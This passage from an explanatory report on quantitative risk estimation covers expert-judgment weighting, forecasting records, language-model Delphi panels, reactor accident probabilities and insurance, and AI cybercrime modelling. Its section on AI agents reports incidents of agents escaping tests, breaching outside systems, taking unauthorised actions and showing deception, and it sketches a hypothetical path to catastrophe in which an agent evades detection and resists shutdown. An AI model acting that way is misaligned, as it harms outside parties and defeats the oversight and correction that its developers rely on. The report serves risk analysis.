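| Expert 14 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 30% |
| Expert 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 28% |
| Expert 8 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 11% |
| Expert 6 | 0.026 | 1.68 | 3% |
| Expert 10 | 0.004 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Expert 1 | 0.000007 | 2.44 | 0 |
| Weighted pool of eight experts | 0.63 | 0.76 | |
| Equal-weight pool | 0.13 | 0.55 | |

Expert 1 gave the narrowest ranges on the seed questions and got no weight. Only eight experts passed the cut-off, six from the Washington workshop and two from the London one. A cut-off chosen to maximise the pool's score would have kept only experts 3 and 14, but the team preferred a wider group.

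If the world warms by 5 °C, the weighted pool's median estimate is that ice sheets will add 51 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance that they will add more than 178 cm. For 2 °C of warming, the figures are 26 cm and 81 cm. After adding the other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming water, the team found that a total rise of over 2 metres by 2100 was plausible in the hotter scenario and advised planners to consider it.

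Experts with good calibration scores still disagreed. Kurowicka and colleagues calculate that for 2100, with 5 °C of warming, expert 3 expected an average of 79 cm of sea level rise from the ice sheets and expert 14 an average of 43 cm. The seed questions could not show which of them was right about the ice sheets.

Excluding experts had a larger effect than weighting those who remained. Weighting the remaining eight equally would have raised the median for 2100 at 5 °C from 43 cm to 46 cm. These figures leave out about 8 cm from ice loss already under way in the 2000s. In a simpler calculation that treats the processes as independent, pooling all 20 experts equally gives 81 cm, while pooling the two with the best scores gives 51 cm.

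The team also asked the experts how likely several bad outcomes were to happen together. For example, if ice flow from Greenland exceeded an expert's 95th percentile, how likely was meltwater to exceed its 95th percentile as well? The answer would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but several experts put it much higher. In the analysis by Kurowicka and colleagues, including these answers raises the chance that ice sheets alone add over 2 metres to sea level by 2100 from 1% to 4.8%, while the median falls slightly. An estimate of the chance of a catastrophe can therefore be several times too low if it ignores how its parts are related, even when every part is right.

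Further research does not always narrow the range. In the team's 2012 study, the 90% range for 2100 was 10 to 84 cm, for about 3.5 °C of warming. The 2018 range was slightly wider, from −5 to 73 cm, even though it was for only 2 °C. By then, glaciologists had learned of new ways in which ice sheets might collapse.

### Discussion and equal weights

Good seed questions take time to write, so many panels skip the scoring and weight every expert equally. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Hanea and colleagues described in a 2017 paper, relies on discussion instead. Experts first research a question and make private estimates. A facilitator then shows them the group's anonymous answers, and they discuss why the answers differ. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these second estimates, often with equal weights.

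Discussion can expose a misread question or bring out evidence that only one person knew about, but it can't show whether the most persuasive person is usually right. An analyst can combine discussion with testing by adding seed questions to an IDEA panel. The ice-sheet team let its experts discuss the target questions before answering and showed them provisional results on the second day, but few changed their answers.

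Analysts who weight experts equally still have to choose whether to average the experts' percentiles or their probability distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert with a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another with a 90% range of 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts thought very unlikely, while averaging the distributions keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

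Averaging experts' best guesses can give a very different result from combining their full probability distributions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the combined distributions had medians close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance. Averaging experts' best guesses about AI risk could lead to the same mistake.

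### Do the weights help on new questions?

The ice-sheet pool's calibration score of 0.63 overstates how well the method performs, because the team used the same 16 seed questions to set the weights and calculate the score. Nobody can check the target estimates until 2050 at the earliest, so researchers use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing the pool on the rest.

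Early results were mixed. Clemen, who first raised the problem, looked at 14 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng examined up to 40 studies and found that the weighted pools did worse on questions not used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) recount these criticisms in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* and report a test on 33 newer and generally better-run studies. When they used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, the weighted pool had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. By 2020, Cooke and colleagues had extended the count to 42 of 49 studies.

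This advantage comes from narrower ranges, which made the performance-weighted pools informative enough to make up for their lower calibration scores. On the held-out questions, calibration scores across the 49 studies averaged 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Narrower ranges suit an engineer who must choose the height of a sea wall and can't afford to prepare for everything. Someone whose main worry is missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider ranges of an equal-weight pool.

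Even so, there is a strong case for testing experts. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in these studies had calibration scores below 0.05. To see whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of the shuffled results; by luck alone, only two or three would be. They think luck might still explain all the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

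The weights of individual experts are less stable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the ice-sheet weights with every possible set of 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these 560 versions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. These versions used the cut-off that gave the best-scoring pool, which often leaves very few experts. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but can't validate any particular pool.

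### When the seeds share a surprise

The chi-squared test assumes that the seed questions are independent, and they often aren't. A warm summer can melt more ice than expected on many glaciers at once. An expert who underestimated the melting on ten of them would seem to have made ten separate mistakes, although the warm summer caused them all.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulates how related seeds affect experts' calibration scores. With 100 strongly related seeds, the usual score rejected 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. With ten seeds, it rejected at most 14%. The simplest correction divides the test statistic by a "design effect", which measures how much the seeds overlap. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21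 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

With a design effect of 1.5, the statistic for the invented expert above falls from 10.6 to 7.1, and the calibration score rises from 0.014 to about 0.07. The better expert's score rises only from 0.83 to 0.90, so the ratio between their scores falls from 60 to 13.

Writing more seed questions doesn't solve the problem. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them gives no more information than about 15 independent seeds. And if every answer turns out higher than the experts expected, then even with the correction, a single set of answers can't show whether the experts share a bias or one unusual event surprised them all.

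### Seed questions for AI risk

A panel on AI risk could answer seed questions about the losses the FBI will report next year for complaints mentioning AI, how long companies will take to repair half of a given list of software flaws, and the length of the longest outage at a major AI provider in the next six months. AI developers could supply other questions from unpublished records, such as how often an agent tried to get out of its test environment in the last million runs. Cooke and colleagues observe that good seed questions often come from measurements that somebody has made but not published.

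These questions would reveal which experts are severely overconfident, which is useful because many experts fail such tests. But they can't show whether an expert is good at estimating very small probabilities. The ice-sheet seed questions tested the experts' 5th and 95th percentiles, and with 16 questions even a perfect expert would expect only one or two true answers to fall outside that range. If an AI expert gave a 0.1% chance to each of a series of unrelated events whose real chance was 1%, the series would need about 300 events to have a 95% chance that at least one happened, and a single occurrence would be only weak evidence of the error.

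Skill on the seed questions may also fail to carry over to the target questions. The shuffling test shows that some experts are consistently better across seed questions, but those questions come from the same field and are usually answered in the same sitting. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-validation results might not extend to the target questions if the differences between experts arise from something particular to the seeds. The gap between seed and target is moderate when a glaciologist is tested on Iceland's ice caps and then asked about Greenland's, but much larger when someone is tested on next year's fraud losses and then asked about the chance that an AI system escapes human control.

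### What forecasting records show

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people short-term and long-term questions. Some were specialists in AI and other risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on mostly short-term questions about world events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3%. Months of debate did little to close the gap.

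Some of the short-term questions have since been answered. Superforecasters had put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists at 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. When the institute reviewed such results that year, it found no clear relation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. Weighting participants by their records would therefore not have settled whether 0.38% or 3% was nearer the truth.

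Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

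So it would be a mistake to choose a panel on AI progress by its members' records on elections and wars. But Todd's results don't show that company leaders should get most of the weight in estimates of AI catastrophe. Revenue and test scores both rise when AI improves faster than expected, so the same surprise affects many of these forecasts. If every pair had a correlation of at least 0.5, then by Calleo's formula any number of them would be worth at most about seven independent questions. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will do well whenever progress is rapid, even without understanding its causes. Company leaders also have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress.

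Forecasting AI capabilities is also only part of estimating the harm they could do. The ice-sheet team specified the amount of warming and asked glaciologists only about ice. An AI panel could likewise specify what a model can do and ask security specialists how many attacks on hospitals would succeed with its help. People with good records of forecasting AI progress could estimate when such a model will arrive. Each group would answer seed questions from its own field, so a poor forecaster of AI progress could still get full weight on hospital security.

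The panel should also ask which bad outcomes are likely to occur together. For instance, if attacks using a new model grew faster than a specialist's 95th-percentile estimate, how likely is it that repairs would also take longer than the 95th-percentile estimate? A shortage of skilled defenders could cause both.

### Panels of language models

Human panels are slow and expensive, and AI models can change before a panel finishes. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replace the experts with language models. They give one model five roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and ask for an estimate, a range and reasons from each. Another copy of the model summarises the answers without attributing them, and the model then revises its estimate in each role.

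To test the panels, Lorenz and Fritz used published scores of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one score at a time and asked a panel to predict it from the others. The five members each answered only once, without the discussion round. Estimates from the two leading models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their typical error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other scores.

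Most of this success came from knowing which AI agents had taken the tests. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the tests, the correlations on two of the three sets fell below zero. Knowing the agent is a reasonable basis for predicting its score, because a model that is good at one set of hacking tasks is usually good at another. Estimating how often criminals will succeed against real companies is much harder, and no table of similar results exists for it. On one test set, the largest error came where the hidden agent had outperformed all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate. Estimates of catastrophe from future models require much more extrapolation.

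The panels also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Their plausibility ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. A glaciologist whose 90% ranges missed six answers out of ten, split evenly between high and low, would have a calibration score of about 0.002 and receive no weight in the pooled ice-sheet estimate.

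A high correlation between estimates and true values is especially weak evidence that estimates of rare events are accurate. If the true yearly chances of three disasters are 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, estimates of 1%, 2% and 3% correlate perfectly with them but are all ten times too high. A small average error in percentage points is no better evidence. An error of 5 points matters little when estimating the success rate of an agent that completes half its tasks, but it would turn a 0.1% chance of catastrophe into 5.1%.

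Estimates of benchmark scores can be checked against the actual scores. But a single attack can't establish the chance that a certain kind of attacker succeeds against a certain kind of hospital, since a success is consistent with a true rate of 5% or 50%. Lorenz and Fritz accept that their tests can rule out a bad estimator but can't prove that a good one is right about such probabilities. They treat agreement with human experts as supporting evidence. On how much AI would help people write malware, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 17. But language models learn from what experts have written and may repeat their mistakes.

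Five roles played by one model are also much less independent than five separate experts. On questions from SaferAI's study of AI-assisted cybercrime, different roles on the same model gave estimates that differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 after they saw a summary of the group's answers. Different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points. The final agreement within a panel is therefore a poor measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and comparing several models is a better guide.

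Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ice-sheet study with two models, which may have seen its results in training. For 2050, in the hotter scenario, both models' medians were about half the glaciologists'. For 2300, the models differed by a factor of 2.6. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 measurements made since 2018, its medians fell by 11% to 28%. Nobody knows yet whether the new medians are more accurate, but reconvening 22 glaciologists to review the same measurements would have taken months.

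This speed means analysts could use language models to find unclear questions before taking up a human panel's time. When the models' estimates of ransom payments were far below those of human experts, their written reasoning showed that they had interpreted an ambiguous question differently, and clearer wording removed most of the gap. Analysts could also add a language model to the panel and score it on the same seed questions, as long as the answers became known only after its training ended.

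## Reactor accidents: calculated probabilities compared with what happened

Risk estimates for nuclear reactors can be compared with several accidents. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as the Rasmussen Report after its director, Norman Rasmussen. The study estimated the probability of serious core damage at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by then, too few to find such a low rate by counting accidents, so Rasmussen's team calculated it from the ways in which a plant's equipment and staff could fail.

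### From a power cut to a damaged core

The NRC traces this approach to a 1967 proposal by Farmer to estimate probabilities for a wide range of accidents instead of dividing them into "credible" and "incredible" ones. Analysts estimate these probabilities with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a disturbance and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a safeguard to its possible causes.

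Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years on average (all the figures in this example are invented). The reactor shuts down, but its fuel still gives off heat, and the cooling pumps need electricity. The plant has two diesel generators. If both fail, the operators have a few hours to restore power, and there is a 10% chance that they won't manage it in time.

The fault tree gives the chance that the generators fail. A generator won't run if its battery is flat (0.5%), its fuel pump is broken (1%) or it is out of service for repairs (0.5%). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate and adds the probabilities to get about 2%. The plant loses all backup power only if both generators fail, so the analyst joins the two failures with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The event tree then has three paths.

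| Does a generator run? | Do the operators restore power in time? | Outcome | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Safe | 0.04998 |
| No | Yes | Safe | 0.000018 |
| No | No | Core damage | 0.000002 |

Core damage from this cause therefore happens once in 500,000 years. A full assessment adds up thousands of such paths.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the generators fail independently. Suppose that 5% of generator failures come from something that disables every generator at once, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel. The chance of losing both is then about 0.0014 (0.001 + 0.019²) instead of 0.0004. The next table shows the effect of adding a third generator.

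| | Independent failures | 5% of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two generators | 1 in 500,000 years | 1 in 150,000 years |
| Three generators | 1 in 25 million years | 1 in 200,000 years |

If failures are independent, the third generator cuts the risk by a factor of 50. With the shared cause, it cuts the risk by only about a quarter, and an analyst who overlooked that cause would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 100. The event that first disrupts the plant can also be the shared cause. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the resulting tsunami flooded backup generators.

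### Three Mile Island and later accidents

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, but couldn't say whether the estimates were too high or too low. The economist William Wood, a former NRC analyst, saw one reason to suspect they were too low, which is that analysts can't be sure they have listed every path to an accident, and each path they omit lowers the total.

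In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered severe core damage. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident in the first 500 reactor-years would have been 2.5%. In *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, Wood made a similar comparison using the $25 million paid to settle damage claims. The study implied that an accident this costly would happen once in 33,000 reactor-years, which gives a 1.5% chance of one in the first 500. Wood thought this ruled out the study's estimate. Multiplying the study's probabilities by 66 would match the single accident on record, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group critical of the industry, had already proposed corrections of about that size.

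One accident can't establish a correction factor, but there have been others. The table compares several counts with the study's 1 in 20,000. The first three are Cochran's, as the NRC reports them. The last two come from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), which counted accidents serious enough to end a reactor's working life.

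| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the study's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 worldwide, including some early reactors | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 15 |
| 6 worldwide, without the doubtful cases | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 | 8 |
| 3 at Fukushima, among reactors with similar containments | 1,900 | 1 in 630 | 32 |
| 1 among large American water-cooled reactors, to 1981 | 416 | 1 in 416 | 48 |
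| 2 among all American commercial reactors, to 1981 | 539 | 1 in 270 | 74 |

Every count exceeds the study's estimate, but the counts differ by a factor of almost ten, depending on which reactors and accidents the analyst includes. Chernick and colleagues themselves considered the last count a questionable guide to modern reactors.

The NRC objects to all such counts because they treat reactors as interchangeable. Its risk assessments suggest that core damage is more than ten times as likely at some American plants as at others, and engineers have made major safety improvements over the years. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately also treats one tsunami as three independent accidents. If they count as one accident, the figure in the second row falls to 1 in 3,850, about five times the study's estimate.

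These are good reasons not to apply a worldwide average to a particular plant today. They are less convincing as a defence of the 1975 estimate, because improvements made after Three Mile Island can't explain why a reactor without them failed so early. If the repairs after each accident made that accident irrelevant, no accident could ever be evidence against a calculated probability.

The NRC has better evidence for the individual parts of the calculation. Pumps and valves are similar enough from plant to plant for analysts to pool their records, and the failure rates used in later assessments broadly agree with those records. Early assessments overestimated how often some disturbances would occur. The known omissions were more serious. The 1975 study gave only a cursory analysis of a fire that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and detailed fire models came later. Early assessments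 also concentrated on reactors at full power, but a French study later found that core damage could be about as likely when a reactor was shut down. UCS's *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* lists further gaps, including design faults, damage from ageing and accidents in the pools that hold used fuel.

GAO thought the NRC was making reasonable use of risk assessment, but advised against using the estimates as the sole or primary basis for decisions. This advice fits the evidence, since plant owners can use a fault tree to find that a third generator adds little protection even if the total probability they calculate with it is ten times too low.

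### Scoring near misses

The Lewis group also recommended greater use of operating records. At an NRC meeting on the results, NRC chairman Palladino said the recommendation had led to a programme to study accident precursors. The NRC's *Precursors To Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* defines these as events that went part of the way towards core damage but stopped because the later failures needed to cause it didn't happen.

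Analysts score a precursor by its conditional core damage probability, the chance that it would have led to core damage. They calculate this by marking the equipment as failed in the plant's event and fault trees. For a broken coolant pump, UCS explains, this means changing its chance of working to zero.

In the example above, suppose the plant loses outside power and one generator fails to start. Core damage then occurs only if the second generator and the operators also fail. If the generators are independent, the score is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. With the shared cause, the first failure makes a second more likely, and the score rises to about 1 in 150.

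Adding up the scores gives an expected number of accidents. Fifty events in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a score of 0.002, would imply 0.1 accidents, or one in 10,000 reactor-years. An analyst who counted only actual accidents would probably have found none. The larger sample is an advantage, but any errors in the trees used to calculate the scores carry over into the estimate.

Taylor (1992), in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, added up the scores for American reactors by year. The Browns Ferry fire made up 93% of the 1975 total, and Three Mile Island made up nearly all of the 1979 total, although analysts had found 34 precursors that year. Events with scores above 1 in 10 largely disappeared in the 1980s, while minor ones continued at a fairly constant rate, so a simple count of near misses could have hidden most of the improvement. Taylor trusted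 the downward trend but warned that the absolute level was very uncertain. The analysts used generic trees for the many plants that had none of their own, and they left out earthquakes and floods.

### AI agents outside their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and breached outside systems. These breaches resemble precursors. OpenAI and a British government safety institute disclosed more cases on 5 August (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). The British evaluation found that agents using models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). None of these incidents became a catastrophe. To score them, an analyst would have to estimate how likely each was to become one.

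A reactor analyst can look up which safeguards remained and how often each fails. An analyst scoring an escaped AI agent would first have to decide what else must go wrong for a catastrophe to follow. One possible path has three steps: nobody notices in time, the agent gains lasting control of many computers, and people can't shut it down. An analyst who gives each step a 50% chance gets a score of 1 in 8, while one who gives each step 1% gets 1 in a million. Neither has a failure record to show that the other is wrong. The steps may also share a cause, because an agent skilled enough to avoid detection is probably harder to shut down.

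The incidents put only a weak upper limit on the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. If a hypothetical ten comparable escapes had caused no catastrophe, the chance per escape would be below about 26% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 escapes without a catastrophe. Even then, the limit would be little evidence about next year's models, which may do more once they escape.

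So nobody could defend a single conditional probability of catastrophe for these incidents, and a range from one in a million to one in four is too wide to be useful. Narrower questions are more promising. Investigators could use access records to estimate the chance that an agent would have reached a second organisation if the first had not noticed it. They could also rank incidents by how many safeguards were left and whether the developer or the victim discovered the problem. If the rankings followed fixed rules, they might show whether escapes were becoming more serious. Taylor similarly trusted the decline in the reactor scores more than their level.

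A trend is meaningful only if reporting stays consistent. Changes in reporting rules made the minor reactor events hard to compare over time. Several AI disclosures came within about two weeks of one another, but that timing may reflect when developers looked for escapes more than when agents escaped.

A decline could also mislead if failures became harder to see. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from MIRI, which opposes building superintelligent AI, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can also train it to deceive the testers. The number of recorded precursors would then fall while the danger stayed the same or grew.

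### When the calculation may be wrong

The *Reactor Safety Study* gave probabilities as low as one in a billion per reactor per year for its most extreme accidents. By Wood's account, these could kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and do $14 billion of property damage. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue against taking such figures at face value, because a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then

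P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the calculated probability is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is 1,000 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Even if further work reduced the calculated probability to 10⁻¹², the total would still be about one in a million. Lowering the total would require making the argument more reliable or showing that a flaw in it would be harmless.

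Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Physicists' earlier calculations of whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere did hold up. According to MIRI, Arthur Compton had decided to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of that was above 3 in a million.

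Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the chance that a collider in New York State would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion. The case supports the warning about hidden flaws, although the flawed analysis was still right that the risk was low.

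*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, expressed far more confidence, speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper uses the model-error argument to question how much such a number can mean.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that an error could just as easily mean the risk is lower than calculated. They answer that this is true of moderate probabilities, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that no safety case could ever succeed, because some chance of error always remains. They reply that independent arguments can reduce that chance. The analysis that Mangano co-wrote argued that any black holes would evaporate, that they would lose their electric charge only if they evaporated, and that dense stars would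 already have been destroyed if stable black holes were dangerous. Each argument offers some protection if the previous one fails.

The same allowance for error applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of 10⁻⁹ should be kept, the combined estimate is about 10⁻⁷, or 100 times the report's figure.

A harder objection is that the two figures of 1 in 1,000 are guesses. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, criticises the similar practice of giving precise weights to the models in a logic tree. Experts who can't estimate a hazard precisely have no obvious way to estimate precisely how likely their model is to be right. Zanetti proposes that experts state ranges with different levels of confidence, and that decision-makers require more confidence when more is at stake. For example, an expert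 might have medium confidence that a risk is below 10⁻⁸ and high confidence only that it is below 10⁻⁵. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are unavailable. Their example still works reasonably well as a warning, because it shows that 10⁻⁹ is too confident, though it doesn't show that 10⁻⁶ is right.

The argument has little effect on many estimates of AI risk because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, they are very far from tiny. In Ord and colleagues' example, allowing for error might change 10% to 10.001%. Allowing for error matters much more when the estimate is low. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is seriously flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is (invented figures). The risk is then about 1 in 10,000. Refining the original calculation would not reduce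 that risk much, but an analysis by an outside team using a different method might.

### What nuclear insurers knew

Trout argues that experience proved insurers' estimates of reactor accident risk more accurate than those of the government's engineers. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required owners of commercial reactors to buy liability insurance and capped their liability at $560 million. Private insurers would provide only $60 million of this, so the government covered the rest. The insurers shared their risk through a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Trout writes that their premiums implied one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, 50 times the rate in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

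An analyst can estimate the probability of a claim from an insurance premium. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, found that insurers charged $1,000 a year for each $1 million of cover in the top layer of a typical policy. About 58% of the premium was available to pay claims. If insurers expected to break even, they put the yearly chance of a claim on that layer at $580 / $1 million, or about 1 in 1,700.

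Using the same method, Wood calculated a rate of one accident as costly as Three Mile Island per 1,060 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the first 500 reactor-years was 38%, compared with 1.5% under the study's estimate. This is fairly good evidence for the insurers' estimate, because they set these premiums before the accident and would lose money if they charged too little.

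But as Wood notes, the insurers had accepted a bet that would pay off only if the chance was below 1 in 1,700, and they might have believed it was far below that. The manager of the pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. At that minimum, the premium would have been the same whether insurers believed the chance was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000. Insurers may also have charged extra for taking on an unfamiliar risk. Chernick and colleagues doubted that they needed to, since the worst possible insured loss in 1980 would have cost American insurers only about 4% of a year's profits at the companies the study examined.

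Trout's figure of 1 in 400 is weaker evidence than Denenberg's because Chernick and colleagues derived it from premiums for 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then, dividing one accident by the 416 reactor-years of large American reactors gave nearly the same answer. Trout also cites Taylor's memo as confirmation, but Taylor was comparing the risk in different years and warned that the absolute values were very uncertain. Measured against Cochran's worldwide count of six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, 1 in 400 is about six times too high and the Reactor Safety Study's rate is about eight times too low. Neither was accurate, although an insurer that overestimates the risk will usually stay solvent.

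Inspection is a more convincing part of Trout's case. The pool's engineers visit insured plants and add surcharges for those they consider riskier. Their ratings correlate with NRC reports and with a usually private safety index from the industry's own institute. This suggests that inspectors can tell safer plants from riskier ones even when there have been very few accidents. It doesn't show that they know the average accident rate, since doubling every plant's premium would leave the ranking unchanged. The pool has also never had to price the full cost of the worst accidents, because its policies have limits.

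Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wants developers of the most advanced AI models to carry similar compulsory insurance. Trout's earlier proposal, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have" caused them. Insurers would then need at least a rough probability that a model's escape from a test environment would lead to catastrophic losses, so that they could decide which escapes came close enough to count.

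A reactor inspector who finds a faulty generator can trace its effect through the plant's event tree. Researchers are adapting such trees to AI, but the failure rates to put in them are mostly missing. Without those rates, an AI insurer's inspectors could still do useful tests, such as trying to get an agent out of a developer's test environment and checking how quickly staff noticed. The insurer could charge more if nobody did. It might then charge careless developers more than careful ones but still have little idea whether its premiums as a whole were high enough.

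## AI-assisted cybercrime: a risk model built step by step

Reactor analysts can look up how often a pump or a generator fails. SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, has tried to produce comparable figures for AI-assisted cybercrime, where police and security companies have at least some records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method in six steps. Its summary of the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, compares the work with the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* and warns that the first estimates won't be perfect.

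### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. SaferAI's starting lists allow 560 combinations, so the team kept a few that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. In one, experienced criminals use ransomware to extort money from small companies.

Next, the team splits each scenario into four parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success causes. Multiplying them gives the expected yearly loss. The team further splits the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and stealing data, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Smaller steps are easier to match with tests of AI, but they can leave out routes that an expert judging the whole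 attack would have considered.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers made no significant use of AI. The team takes figures from past incidents and asks a specialist to review them. To test the review, the team falsified 3 of 12 probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer could spot planted errors, but it doesn't establish that the other nine figures were right.

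The team then picks indicators of what an AI model can do. It uses benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) because they are cheap to run on each new model. Experiments with human attackers would be more informative, but are expensive and quickly go out of date.

In the fifth step, experts estimate uplift. They consider one benchmark task at a time and assume that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. They then estimate each parameter for attackers who have that model. They follow the IDEA protocol, discussing their first estimates and then revising them. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

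Finally, a computer simulates the total. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Each run uses only one expert so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with an optimist's.

The resulting spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. An average of $62.5 million could come from dozens of thefts every year or from one $3.1 billion attack every 50 years. An insurer would need far more capital to cover the single large attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk where a few extreme losses dominate, and recommend modelling those separately.

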